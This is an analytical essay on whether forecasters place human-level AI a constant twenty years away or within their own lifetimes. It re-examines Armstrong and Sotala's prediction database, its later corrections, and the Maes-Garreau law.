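# The constant-horizon pattern in AI predictions and the Maes-Garreau law

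## Two claims about when people predict human-level AI

People have been predicting when human-level artificial intelligence will arrive since the first computers of the 1940s. The term covers AI that matches people across most cognitive work; many authors write artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. Two claims about these predictions have become folklore in the field. One is that forecasters always place human-level AI about twenty years away. The other, the Maes-Garreau law, is that they place it within their own lifetimes or, in a sharper version, shortly before they expect to die. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested both claims against a database of public predictions and called them "folk theorems".

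If either claim is right, the predicted dates carry little information about the state of AI research. If forecasters would have said "twenty years" in both 1960 and 1990, the number mostly reflects what sounds reasonable to them. If the lifetime claim is right, a forecaster's birth year would predict their answer better than anything happening in a laboratory. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, makes this point about wishful thinking in general, which reduces accuracy because the wish is unrelated to when the technology will appear.

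Some current plans depend on such dates. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030, so they concentrate on protections that engineers can add quickly to existing methods. A reader who believes that predicted dates for AI always get pushed back will discount the 2030 date, and perhaps also the need to act quickly.

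### How the Maes-Garreau law arose

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, her former postdoctoral supervisor, attended the festival and described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the passage. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that human consciousness would be downloaded into silicon. She plotted the date each person predicted along with the year that person would turn seventy. By Brooks's account, the two matched in every case.

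Nobody can check this claim because, according to Kelly (2007) in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. The contents list in Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) has an entry for Maes, but it is for a different piece, "Building Artificial Creatures". The surviving accounts don't give the number of people on the plot, their names, or a rule for how close a date had to come to count as a match. Seventy is also a rough stand-in for age at death, since plenty of people can expect to live well past it.

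Kelly's account suggests a motive for predicting early dates. He says Maes's colleagues thought that human engineers were far from being able to download a mind, but that the first superhuman AI could develop the technology almost at once, at a moment they called the Singularity. Anyone still alive then could live indefinitely, so they needed to survive until it came. People with these beliefs have a very strong reason to want an early date, because whether they die depends on whether AI arrives in their lifetime.

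AI Impacts suggests that the law may fit forecasts of uploading or the Singularity better than forecasts of human-level AI, because uploading or the Singularity might save a person's life and human-level AI would not obviously do so. That seems right for most forecasters, but it is less convincing for the group Maes described, because they expected uploading or the Singularity to follow quickly from human-level AI.

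The journalist Joel Garreau found the same hope among believers in the Singularity while reporting for his book *Radical Evolution*. According to Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, Garreau extended the observation to other technologies: once a technology seems plausible, people tend to predict that it will arrive within their lifetimes. Kelly turned the two observations into a law and named it after Maes and Garreau. He defined the Maes-Garreau Point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its author is still alive, and set it one year short of the author's life expectancy. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point".

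Kelly also suggested a cause unrelated to fear of death. When change speeds up, people find it hard to picture the world after they are gone, so the events they can picture fall within their own lifetimes. He acknowledged that his evidence was thin, since apart from a small count of Singularity predictions, he had not checked many forecasts to confirm the general law.

### Within a lifetime, or just before death

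The name "Maes-Garreau law" is used for two different claims. Kelly's formal statement is the weaker claim that predicted dates fall sometime before the forecaster's expected death. His story about Maes's colleagues supports a stronger reading, in which the dates cluster just before death. AI Impacts and Armstrong and Sotala both use the stronger reading, and Armstrong and Sotala associate it with the phrase "Rapture of the Nerds".

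A forecaster born in 1950 with a life expectancy of eighty has a Maes-Garreau Point of 2029. If she predicts in 1990 that human-level AI will arrive in 2005, her prediction fits the weak reading but not the strong one. A prediction of 2028 fits both, and 2060 fits neither. The weak reading is much easier for young forecasters to satisfy because, with the same life expectancy, a forecaster of 25 has 54 years in which to place the date and a forecaster of 70 has nine.

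Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came close to stating the weak reading in 1961, when he wrote at age 33 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes the line and adds that Minsky died in 2016. Nothing in the line implies a date just before his death, and Minsky could have meant 1975 or 2010.

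A forecaster's lifespan can also affect the predicted dates when the forecaster isn't hoping to be saved by the technology. When Brooks published a list of dated technology predictions, he stopped at January 1, 2050, when he would be 95, and one of his ways of specifying a date was the label "Not In My Lifetime". He explained that by then he would probably be too exhausted to argue about whether he had been right. A reader who saw only the dates might mistake this cut-off for wishful thinking.

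### Always twenty years away

The clearest statement of the other claim is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that in the 1940s people often expected machines with human general intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since receded "at a rate of one year per year". He calls two decades a "sweet spot" for predictions of radical change. Most technologies that will matter greatly in five or ten years are already in limited use, and those less than fifteen years off probably exist as laboratory prototypes, so anyone who makes a short forecast can be asked where the prototype is. Twenty years is near enough to hold people's attention but leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe.

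Bostrom adds that a typical forecaster may have about twenty years left in their career, which limits the damage to their reputation if the forecast fails. Armstrong and Sotala report a similar explanation for a range of fifteen to twenty-five years, in which the forecaster gets credit for working on something relevant and never has to face the result. But this motive can explain a twenty-year horizon only as an average, because it should produce different horizons at different ages. A researcher of 60 could be safe with a ten-year forecast, while one of 30 would need nearer forty.

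The standard example comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser warns that the surrounding passage makes it less clear that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of work, including jobs in rough physical surroundings, some unprogrammed problem solving, and face-to-face services.

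The warning is fair, but the passage is inconclusive. Comparative advantage concerns which tasks are worth leaving to people, and people can have it even if machines do everything better. Simon distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what would happen "economically". Read literally, he did predict that machines would be fully capable by 1980, and that people would still have work.

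A single forecast cannot show that the date is *always* twenty years off. That would take a series of forecasts, such as one made in 1980 for 2000 and another made in 2000 for 2020. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because the early optimism had visibly failed. "Always" is therefore too strong a word for what experts predicted in the later 1970s.

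A variant of the claim puts the distance at thirty years. It goes back to a 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, in which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He conceded in brackets that, as Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. This remark gave rise to Platt's law, the saying that any AI forecast puts human-level AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, revived the law as an objection to a modern forecast.

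Vinge answered Platt with calendar dates. To avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity", he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Anyone can repeat "within thirty years" every year without appearing to change their mind, but a person who has written down 2030 must either stand by it or visibly revise it.

Even if the pattern held perfectly, it would only describe forecasts. As Bostrom notes, past overprediction does not imply that AI is impossible or will never be developed.

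### Measuring whether a date moves

The arrival date is the calendar year in which a forecaster expects human-level AI. The horizon is the number of years from the forecast to the arrival date. Simon's literal forecast, for example, has an arrival date of 1980 and a horizon of twenty years.

Careful forecasters usually give a median forecast, the date by which they see a 50% chance that the event has happened. A median of 2040 leaves a 50% chance that human-level AI comes later or never, so its absence in 2041 would not prove the forecaster wrong. Many older statements contain no median. For example, Muehlhauser records that in 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy expected progress to take "five to 500 years".

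The drift rate is the number of years by which the arrival date moves per calendar year:

drift rate = (later arrival date − earlier arrival date) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

Suppose that in 2020 Ana, Ben and Carla all expect human-level AI in 2040. Ten years later someone asks them again.

| | Arrival date, asked in 2020 | Arrival date, asked in 2030 | Horizon in 2020 | Horizon in 2030 | Drift rate |
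|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2040 | 2040 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 2040 | 2050 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Carla | 2040 | 2035 | 20 | 5 | −0.5 |

Ana has made a fixed-date forecast, so her horizon shrinks by a year each year. Ben shows the constant-horizon pattern that Bostrom and Platt meant. Carla now predicts an earlier date than she did at first. In 2020 nobody could have told the three apart, so a single prediction of "twenty years" is no evidence for the constant-horizon pattern.

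The horizon changes each year by the drift rate minus one. If the drift rate *d* stays constant and below 1, a horizon of *H* years runs out after *H* ÷ (1 − *d*) years. Ana's runs out in 2040 and Carla's in about 2033, while Ben's never does. A horizon can shrink even while the predicted date moves later. For example, someone with a drift rate of 0.5 would keep postponing the date but still reach it in 2060.

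Real records are messier. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for an explosion of machine intelligence, and in 1970 he gave 1994, plus or minus ten years, for an "ultraintelligent machine". All three predictions are as transcribed by Muehlhauser. Between 1962 and 1970, Good's date moved sixteen years later, a drift rate of 2 years per year that passed. Measured from 1959, the rate is about 1.4. Part of this movement may come from Good naming a different machine each time.

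Newer forecasts are also hard to compare because they predict different events. Armstrong and Sotala mean a machine with "human-comparable cognitive performance", while Shah and colleagues require a system to match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A third possible target is a computer that matches the brain's computational power. Kurzweil (2002), in *Review of Flesh and Machines*, notes that Brooks agreed with him that this would happen within a couple of decades, but that they disagreed about the software. A forecaster who switches to a harder target will give a later date even if their view of progress hasn't changed.

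The drift rate also shows that the two folk theorems conflict. A person's expected year of death changes little over time, so a forecaster who always dates AI just before it will have a drift rate near 0. Always saying "twenty years" gives a drift rate of 1, so the same person cannot do both for long. The weak reading of the Maes-Garreau law is compatible with a constant horizon for a while. Suppose Ben always says "twenty years", is 45 in 2020 and expects to live to 80. His 2020 prediction of 2040 falls within his expected lifetime, but by 2040 he will be predicting 2060, five years after his expected death.

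People easily confuse a cluster of horizons with a constant horizon. If a hundred people make forecasts in 2010 and most of them say "twenty years", their horizons cluster, but we can't tell from a single year of data whether the typical horizon stays constant over time. Horizons could also be constant with hardly any cluster, if they ranged from five years to a hundred in 1970, 1990 and 2010, with a median of thirty each time.

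Pooling forecasts from different people can also make the predicted date drift even if no one revises their forecast. Suppose everyone who made a forecast in 1970 said 1990 and never revised it, and an entirely new group in 2000 said 2020, also twenty years ahead. The pooled date has moved thirty years in thirty, a drift rate of 1, although every individual's drift rate is 0. Armstrong and Sotala's finding that predictions fifteen to twenty-five years ahead are the most common is about clustering. Learning whether forecasters move their dates requires asking the same people, or at least comparable groups, more than once.

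## The database of public predictions and its corrections

The usual evidence for the twenty-year claim is a spreadsheet that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for the Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature for predictions about AI from 1950 onwards and found 257, using a definition broad enough to include an argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 entries that gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

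Other researchers have since found a serious error in the analysis and cut the list by about a third. Writers still cite the original result and often state it more strongly than the data support.

### From statements to dates

Hardly any of the 95 predictions gave a probability, so Armstrong reduced each one by hand to a single year, which he called the median estimate. If a forecaster had named a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. For a range he took the midpoint, rounded down, and for a survey he took the answer of the median expert. Some forecasters had predicted something other than human-level AI, such as a childlike AI or a superintelligence. He left those dates unchanged because there were few of them, with roughly equal numbers above and below human level.

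Phrases like "within thirty years" were harder to convert to a single date because they can describe either a range or a deadline, and Armstrong decided case by case. The choice can halve the horizon. A prediction made in 2000 that AI would arrive within forty years gives 2040 if read as a deadline, but 2020, the midpoint, if read as a range. Any "within" statement of 32 to 51 years lands 16 to 25 years ahead if it counts as a range, so the midpoint rule may have produced part of the cluster that Armstrong and Sotala reported. They don't give the number of such cases, so the size of the effect is unknown.

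AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* treats the same kind of statement differently, recording up to two dates for each person: the earliest year by which they imply that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the latest year by which they imply that it is less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. Someone who denies that human-level AI will exist in 2050 gets only the second date. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets 3000 as the first date, even though they may expect it much sooner.

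Armstrong's midpoints may therefore place a date too early, and AI Impacts' reading may place it too late. In the version of the data that AI Impacts later cleaned, Armstrong's method gives a median arrival date of 2030, while the more-likely-than-not years have a median of 2037. This seven-year difference is large because the claim being tested concerns a ten-year band.

### How strong the cluster is

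Armstrong and Sotala sorted the 95 predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Together they make up 34 of the 95 (36%). The paper's abstract gives the range as 15 to 25 years, but the counts start at 16.

The origin of the range matters more than this one-year discrepancy. Before the paper, Armstrong (2012) checked the stereotype that AI is predicted to be twenty to thirty years away in a blog post, *AI timeline predictions*. The histogram didn't quite fit the stereotype, and he observed that fifteen to twenty-five years would fit better. The paper then tested fifteen to twenty-five years as the folk claim. Because that range had been picked to fit the histogram, the data were almost certain to show an excess of predictions within it.

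The predictions are still more bunched than evenly spread dates would be. Twelve of them lay more than 75 years ahead. If the other 83 had been spread evenly over 75 years, a ten-year band would have held about eleven, but this one held 34. There is no particular reason to expect an even spread, though, since well-informed forecasters' predictions would also bunch around some dates.

Nearly two thirds of the predictions (61 of 95) fell outside the band, so "AI is always twenty years away" describes the collection poorly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports a standard deviation of 26 years, even with dates beyond 2100 left out. Gaps of fifty years between two predictions are common.

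The wording of the finding grew stronger between the 2012 and 2014 papers, although the data stayed the same. In the body of the 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala call the expert count "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range. In their conclusion, experts are "systematically preferring" it, and the 2014 paper describes "a strong tendency". The first description is the most accurate. Armstrong ran no significance test, and when a commenter on his post raised the matter, he replied that with so little data and so many possible biases, a test would only create a false sense of certainty.

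### An error about who the experts were

Armstrong and Sotala's harshest conclusion was that expertise added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive. They based it on histograms of the 62 predictions and the 33, which looked almost identical. AI Impacts later discovered that the histograms compared the wrong groups, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The public spreadsheet has no column for expertise. It has a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, with entries such as "outside view", "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The entry is "expert authority" for 62 predictions and something else for 33. Since 62 is also the number of expert predictions in the paper, somebody evidently misread this column as showing whether the person making the prediction was an expert.

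"Expert authority" seems to mean that a prediction rests on the unexplained judgement of an expert, who could be the forecaster or someone a non-expert forecaster relied on. An AI researcher who argued from hardware trends would therefore have counted as a "non-expert", and a journalist who repeated a researcher's hunch would have counted as an "expert". AI Impacts found the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter among the non-experts and the journalist Brad Darrach among the experts. Five people, including Brooks, Kurzweil and Good, were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not on another.

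The paper therefore actually compared predictions that rest on unexplained expert judgement with predictions that rest on anything else. It would be surprising if these differed much. As AI Impacts points out, Kurzweil gives about the same date whether or not he mentions hardware. The error doesn't affect the combined count of 34 in 95, which is the same however the forecasters are sorted.

To get closer to the intended comparison, AI Impacts divided the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. Armstrong then counted the predictions again by group.

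| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still showed a clear tendency to predict 10 to 25 years, but he also called the data "incredibly sparse". The 54% for AGI researchers is seven of 13 predictions, and the 13% for "others" is probably a single prediction. The tendency is modest among ordinary AI researchers, whose opinion most people would want. About a quarter of them predicted 10 to 25 years, and nearly as many put AI more than 75 years away.

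The total of 36% matches the share in the original analysis, but the new band starts at 10 years and is about 1.5 times as wide, so the cluster in the recount is looser than the one in the paper. Armstrong also switched from his midpoints to AI Impacts' more-likely-than-not years, which tend to be later.

The groups do differ in the dates they give. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who work in neither AI nor futurism. The most optimistic AGI researchers were only about five years ahead of the most optimistic AI researchers, but the gap grew to sixty years or more towards the pessimistic end. These differences don't show which group is right, because AGI researchers may know something that others don't, or people who expect AGI soon may choose to work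 on it.

### What is left of the case against experts

Armstrong and Sotala also argue, independently of the faulty comparison, that experts should be bad at this task. They draw on work by the psychologist James Shanteau and others on when expert judgement is reliable. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts and when they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the arrival of human-level AI is judging a unique event and may wait decades for any feedback. The argument is sound, but it doesn't measure how poor the forecasts are.

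The wide disagreement is more direct evidence that individual predictions are unreliable. If one AI researcher expects AI in 2030 and another in 2080, at least one of them is badly wrong. The middle of the distribution could still be about right.

Armstrong and colleagues add two historical cases. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The proposers had helped create computing and information theory, and Armstrong and colleagues judge that their plan would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, but it was far too optimistic. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that the optimism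 of the day would fade, in part because machines would struggle with the ambiguity of human language.

The Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's prediction were chosen because they are famous, and a sceptic who turns out to be right is more likely to become famous than one who turns out to be wrong. The two cases show that people with expertise in building computers could still make a large error, but not how often outsiders do better. Neither gave a date for human-level AI.

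### How later authors have cited the result

The correction was public by June 2016, when Grace added a note to *Update on all the AI predictions* (2015), a summary for AI Impacts, attributing the match between experts and novices to an error. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's safety strategy still cited the database as showing that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". The strategy uses this to argue against putting much confidence in any particular timeline. Disagreement among forecasters is enough to support that argument, but the claim about experts relies on the error.

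A second distortion is to treat the database as survey data. It consists mainly of statements that people chose to publish without being asked, and people who volunteer a prediction tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. The few surveys in the original list appear as single entries, each reduced to its median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), nevertheless discusses the pattern among the limitations of expert surveys. It describes a "moving horizon" bias in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead "regardless of when asked".

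The phrase "regardless of when asked" also presents a cluster of predictions as a constant horizon, which a single histogram of sixty years of predictions can't establish. Sarma and colleagues do warn that the finding comes from a limited dataset, and they disclose that language models drafted most of the report's text. But the misreading is older than their report. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had already cited the 2014 paper for the claim that predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever one asks. Twenty-five years is the upper end of the range that Armstrong and his co-authors reported.

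### Horizons before and after 2000

AI Impacts cleaned the data before comparing predictions from different periods to see whether horizons had changed. It removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, entries that weren't about general AI and some that seemed to come from a biased search, and it added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. These changes reduced the list from 95 entries to 65.

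When one person had made several predictions less than ten years apart, AI Impacts kept only one of them. This prevents prolific forecasters from being counted several times, but it also discards many of the repeated forecasts that would show whether individuals move their predicted dates. For instance, the rule would leave at most two of Good's forecasts from 1959, 1962 and 1970.

Cleaning the database hardly changed the typical predicted date. By Armstrong's method, the median stayed at 2030 and the mean rose from 2040 to 2046. The mean is of little use here because the list is short, and a single prediction, made in 2012 for the year 3012, raises it by roughly fifteen years.

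On the cleaned data, the correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon is 0.13. The correlation would be about zero if the typical horizon never changed, and negative if all forecasters had the same fixed dates in mind, because later predictions would then have shorter horizons. The result is therefore closer to the constant-horizon pattern, with horizons lengthening slightly over time. With around sixty predictions, though, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and 0.4.

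A bigger problem is that most of the predictions are recent. Of those that AI Impacts could use for this purpose, about 41 date from 2000 or later and only 18 are older. If people had kept predicting the same dates from 2000 to 2012, their horizons would have shrunk by only twelve years, which is hard to detect when the predicted dates vary by 25 years or more. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* therefore warns that the correlation is weak evidence about long-run trends.

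AI Impacts also compared predictions made before 2000 with later ones. For every horizon, it calculated the share of forecasters in each period who expected AI within that many years. The two shares differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily arise by chance. But the samples are too small to show that the periods were alike. With 18 predictions in one and 41 in the other, the gap would have to reach nearly 40 points to be significant under the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way of comparing two distributions, so the test could have missed a large change in horizons.

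The six predictions from before 1980 all have horizons below thirty years, the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so with probability (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. This suggests that early forecasters were more optimistic than later ones, which would mean a drift rate above 1 over the longer period.

I would be wary of that probability if the cut-off was chosen by looking at the chart. AI Impacts states that it chose 2000 as a dividing line without attention to the data, but does not say the same about 1980. The early record also leaves out many pessimists. Armstrong found no prediction from before the 1990s with a horizon of more than fifty years, and he explained that doubters at that time tended to call AI impossible, which gives no date to plot. Later doubters were more likely to say "in a century or two", so they do appear on the chart.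 A change in how sceptics express themselves can therefore look like a lengthening horizon. Michie's 1973 survey of computer scientists, which included doubters, shows no comparable optimism.

### Why failed predictions look like the others

Armstrong and Sotala also examined the 15 of the 95 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI. Most were from before the "AI winter", the slump in funding and interest in the eighties and nineties. The horizons of these failed predictions looked much like those of the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases.

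AI Impacts objects that failed predictions are a sample skewed toward short horizons, because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed. A 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in ten years had failed by 2012, while a thirty-year prediction made the same year had not, however bad the reasoning behind it.

A made-up example, adapted from one by AI Impacts, shows the size of the effect. In each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, thirty people predict when human-level AI will arrive. Each year, ten say in ten years, ten say in twenty and ten say in thirty. At the end of 2010 there is still no human-level AI, and someone collects the predictions that have failed.

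| Horizon | Predictions made | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 30 |
| 20 years | 30 | 20 |
| 30 years | 30 | 10 |

All thirty of the ten-year predictions have failed. Of the thirty-year predictions, only those made in 1980 have failed. Half of the failures are therefore ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions. So when forecasters behave in the same way throughout, the failed predictions should have shorter horizons on average than the full set.

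The full collection of predictions would match the failed ones only if the newest forecasters behaved differently from their predecessors. Suppose another group makes predictions in 2010. To give the full collection the same proportions as the failures, this group would need to make at least sixty ten-year predictions and thirty twenty-year ones, with none at thirty years. A match is thus a sign that recent predictions have shorter horizons than old ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

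The distortion matters in this database because the typical horizon and the typical gap between predictions are both around twenty years. It would be negligible if the predictions were centuries old and had twenty-year horizons, since almost all of the predicted dates would have passed. It matters least for the oldest entries, because the six from before 1980 all had horizons under thirty years and had all failed by 2010.

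Fifteen failures, however, are too few to reveal the skew. In the example, seven or eight of fifteen failed predictions would have a ten-year horizon, compared with five in an unbiased sample. Two histograms that differ by two or three predictions can easily look alike, so the match that Armstrong and Sotala noticed is only weak evidence for or against their conclusion.

The comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 avoids this problem because it includes every prediction from both periods, whether or not its date has passed. AI Impacts accepts that the similarity it found between the two periods counts somewhat against current forecasts, because the early ones did so badly.

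### Who made the predictions

Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in AI Impacts' collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of a close-knit group read and influence each other, so agreement among twenty of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty strangers. The predictions from Kruel's interviews also differ from the rest because he asked for them.

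The three groups are also spread unevenly over time. One commenter who redrew Armstrong's scatterplot noticed a gap in the predictions from about 1978 to 1994. This fits Muehlhauser's reading of the history. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and he found that the second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks such as diagnosis. Few people in that boom predicted when human-level AI would arrive. Comparing early with late predictions therefore largely means comparing the founders of the field with futurists and interviewees two or more decades later.

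The forecasters were also predicting different things. Grace reports that "human-level AI" sometimes meant a near-perfect replica of a person and sometimes software that could undercut a human worker. Forecasters differed on whether the machine had to be conscious and whether its cost mattered. Grace looked for the reasoning behind the dates and found little, so she thought most of them were close to gut reactions.

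Muehlhauser nevertheless offers the closest thing to a drift rate for public predictions. Grace plotted the individual predictions together with the known surveys, and Muehlhauser judged by eye that the median had moved out by about one year per calendar year while staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suspected that people with no real idea of the date settle on something in that range. But the range is wide enough to allow very different drift rates. Over forty years, a horizon could grow from 15 to 45 years, a drift rate of 1.75, or shrink from 45 to 15 years, a rate of 0.25, and still stay within it. His own forecast was similarly wide, with a 70% chance that human-level AI was between 10 and 120 years away.

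The group medians that AI Impacts published allow a rough check, again using the more-likely-than-not years. The data include no AGI researchers before 2000, so they appear only in the last row.

| Group | Median, predictions before 2000 | Median, predictions since 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1988 | 2051 | 63 years later |
| Futurists | 2031 | 2030 | 1 year earlier |
| Others | 2036 | 2101 | 65 years later |
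| All | 2024 | 2042 | 18 years later |

The date AI researchers predicted for human-level AI moved later by 63 years between the two periods. Wang and Potter's search covered 1950 to 2012, so typical predictions from the two periods must have been made less than about 62 years apart, which puts the drift rate for this group above 1. Later AI researchers expected a longer wait for human-level AI than the founders had, though the two groups were largely different people.

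The futurists' date stayed at about 2030, so their drift rate was near 0. This result rests on only eight predictions from the first period and six from the second, so including a few different people could change it.

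## Do forecasters place AI within their own lifetimes?

The futurists' predicted date for AI stayed at about 2030 between the two periods. That would happen if each futurist dated AI just before their own death, but also if they had all read the same few books. Telling these explanations apart requires the forecasters' ages. Counting how many forecasters expect to live to see AI helps test the weak reading of the Maes-Garreau law. Supporting the strong reading requires evidence that predicted dates cluster near the forecasters' deaths, or that older people give shorter horizons.

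### Counting who expects to live to see it

Kelly and a researcher gathered every prediction of the Singularity they could find, along with the forecasters' birth dates. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he reports that half of the predictions placed the Singularity within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming the forecaster lived to 100. He offers this as support for his law. But the law is about "most" predictions, and only half fit it even when forecasters are assumed to reach an age that few people do.

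Kelly is also imprecise about lifespans. He gives the baby boomers, born around 1950 and expected to live about 80 years, a Maes-Garreau Point of 2040, though by his own definition it should be 2029. He notes that several other events were forecast for around 2040: the Singularity, desktop computers with the power of a human brain, China's economy overtaking America's, and a peak in world population. But it is hard to see how a demographer's fear of death would determine when world population peaks.

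Sotala did a similar count for human-level AI, using the database of public predictions, and posted it as a comment on *AI timeline predictions*. He assumed that everyone would live to 80 and checked only whether the predicted date came before death. It did in 31 of the 65 predictions. Some people had made several predictions, so he repeated the count with only the earliest one from each person. Of the 46 people, 19 (41%) expected AI within their lifetimes.

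Sotala's rule for choosing predictions pushed the count down somewhat. He kept a prediction if he knew the forecaster's age, or if the date was so late that the forecaster would obviously be dead. When he didn't know the age, he therefore dropped a prediction of AI in ten years but kept one of AI in two hundred years and counted it as a miss. He also listed the gap between predicted date and expected death for 37 people, presumably those whose ages he knew. Eighteen of them (49%) predicted that AI would arrive by the year of their expected death.

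The assumed lifespan matters much more than this. Sotala's 37 gaps allow a recount with Maes's cut-off of 70 years and Kelly's of 100. The results are approximate because Sotala gave anyone over 80 a life expectancy equal to their current age. The last column applies the same lifespans to Ray Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and predicted, as quoted by Armstrong and Sotala, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

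| Assumed lifespan | Forecasters who expect AI within their lifetime | Kurzweil's 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years | 11 of 37 (30%) | 11 years too late |
| 80 years | 18 of 37 (49%) | 1 year too late |
| 100 years | 27 of 37 (73%) | 19 years to spare |

The weak reading can therefore pass or fail on the same data, depending on how long we assume the forecasters will live. Kurzweil's date could illustrate either reading or neither, but it is not evidence for the law. He is one famous forecaster, and people mention his age because his date happens to fall near the end of an ordinary lifespan.

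### Why "twenty years" fits the weak reading

Suppose a 35-year-old and a 45-year-old both say that AI is twenty years away. They would be 55 and 65 by then, so both predictions fit the weak reading, even if neither person considered their own death when making them. If people live to 80, the same is true of everyone under 60 who says "twenty years". Many forecasters may therefore expect to live to see AI only because most forecasters are young or middle-aged.

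The strong reading makes a different prediction. The table compares people who always say AI is twenty years away with people who always say it will arrive when they are 78, two years before they die at 80.

| Forecaster's age | Always "twenty years": age when AI arrives | Within lifetime? | Always two years before death: horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 55 | Yes | 43 years |
| 45 | 65 | Yes | 33 years |
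| 55 | 75 | Yes | 23 years |
| 65 | 85 | No | 13 years |
| 75 | 95 | No | 3 years |

Under the strong reading, each extra year of age shortens the horizon by a year. The last column averages 23 years, so the average horizon alone would hardly distinguish these people from those who always say "twenty years". Telling the two groups apart would require comparing the horizons of younger and older people within a survey.

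Shuffling can remove the confound from a count like Sotala's. An analyst would pair each forecaster's age with a horizon drawn at random from the whole group, count how many of these pairings have the forecaster living to see AI, and compare the result with the real count. If everyone says "twenty years", shuffling changes nothing and the two counts are equal. For the five people in the last column, the real count is five, but the shuffled count averages three, because a 65-year-old may now draw a horizon of 43 years. Only a real count well above the shuffled one would show that people fit their dates to their own lives.

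If forecasters' horizons shrink as they age, that would not prove that fear of death is responsible. Forecasters who want their predicted date to fall safely after retirement would show the same pattern, except that their dates would cluster around the year they turn 65 or 70 instead of 80. If horizons don't shrink with age, that counts against both motives.

### Looking for dates near death

Armstrong and Sotala tested the strong reading of the law, that forecasters' predicted dates for AI fall near the end of their own lives. They compared the predicted date with the forecaster's expected date of death for the 55 predictions where they could estimate it. Twelve predictions (22%) fell within five years of that date. According to Brooks, every date in Maes's plot had matched.

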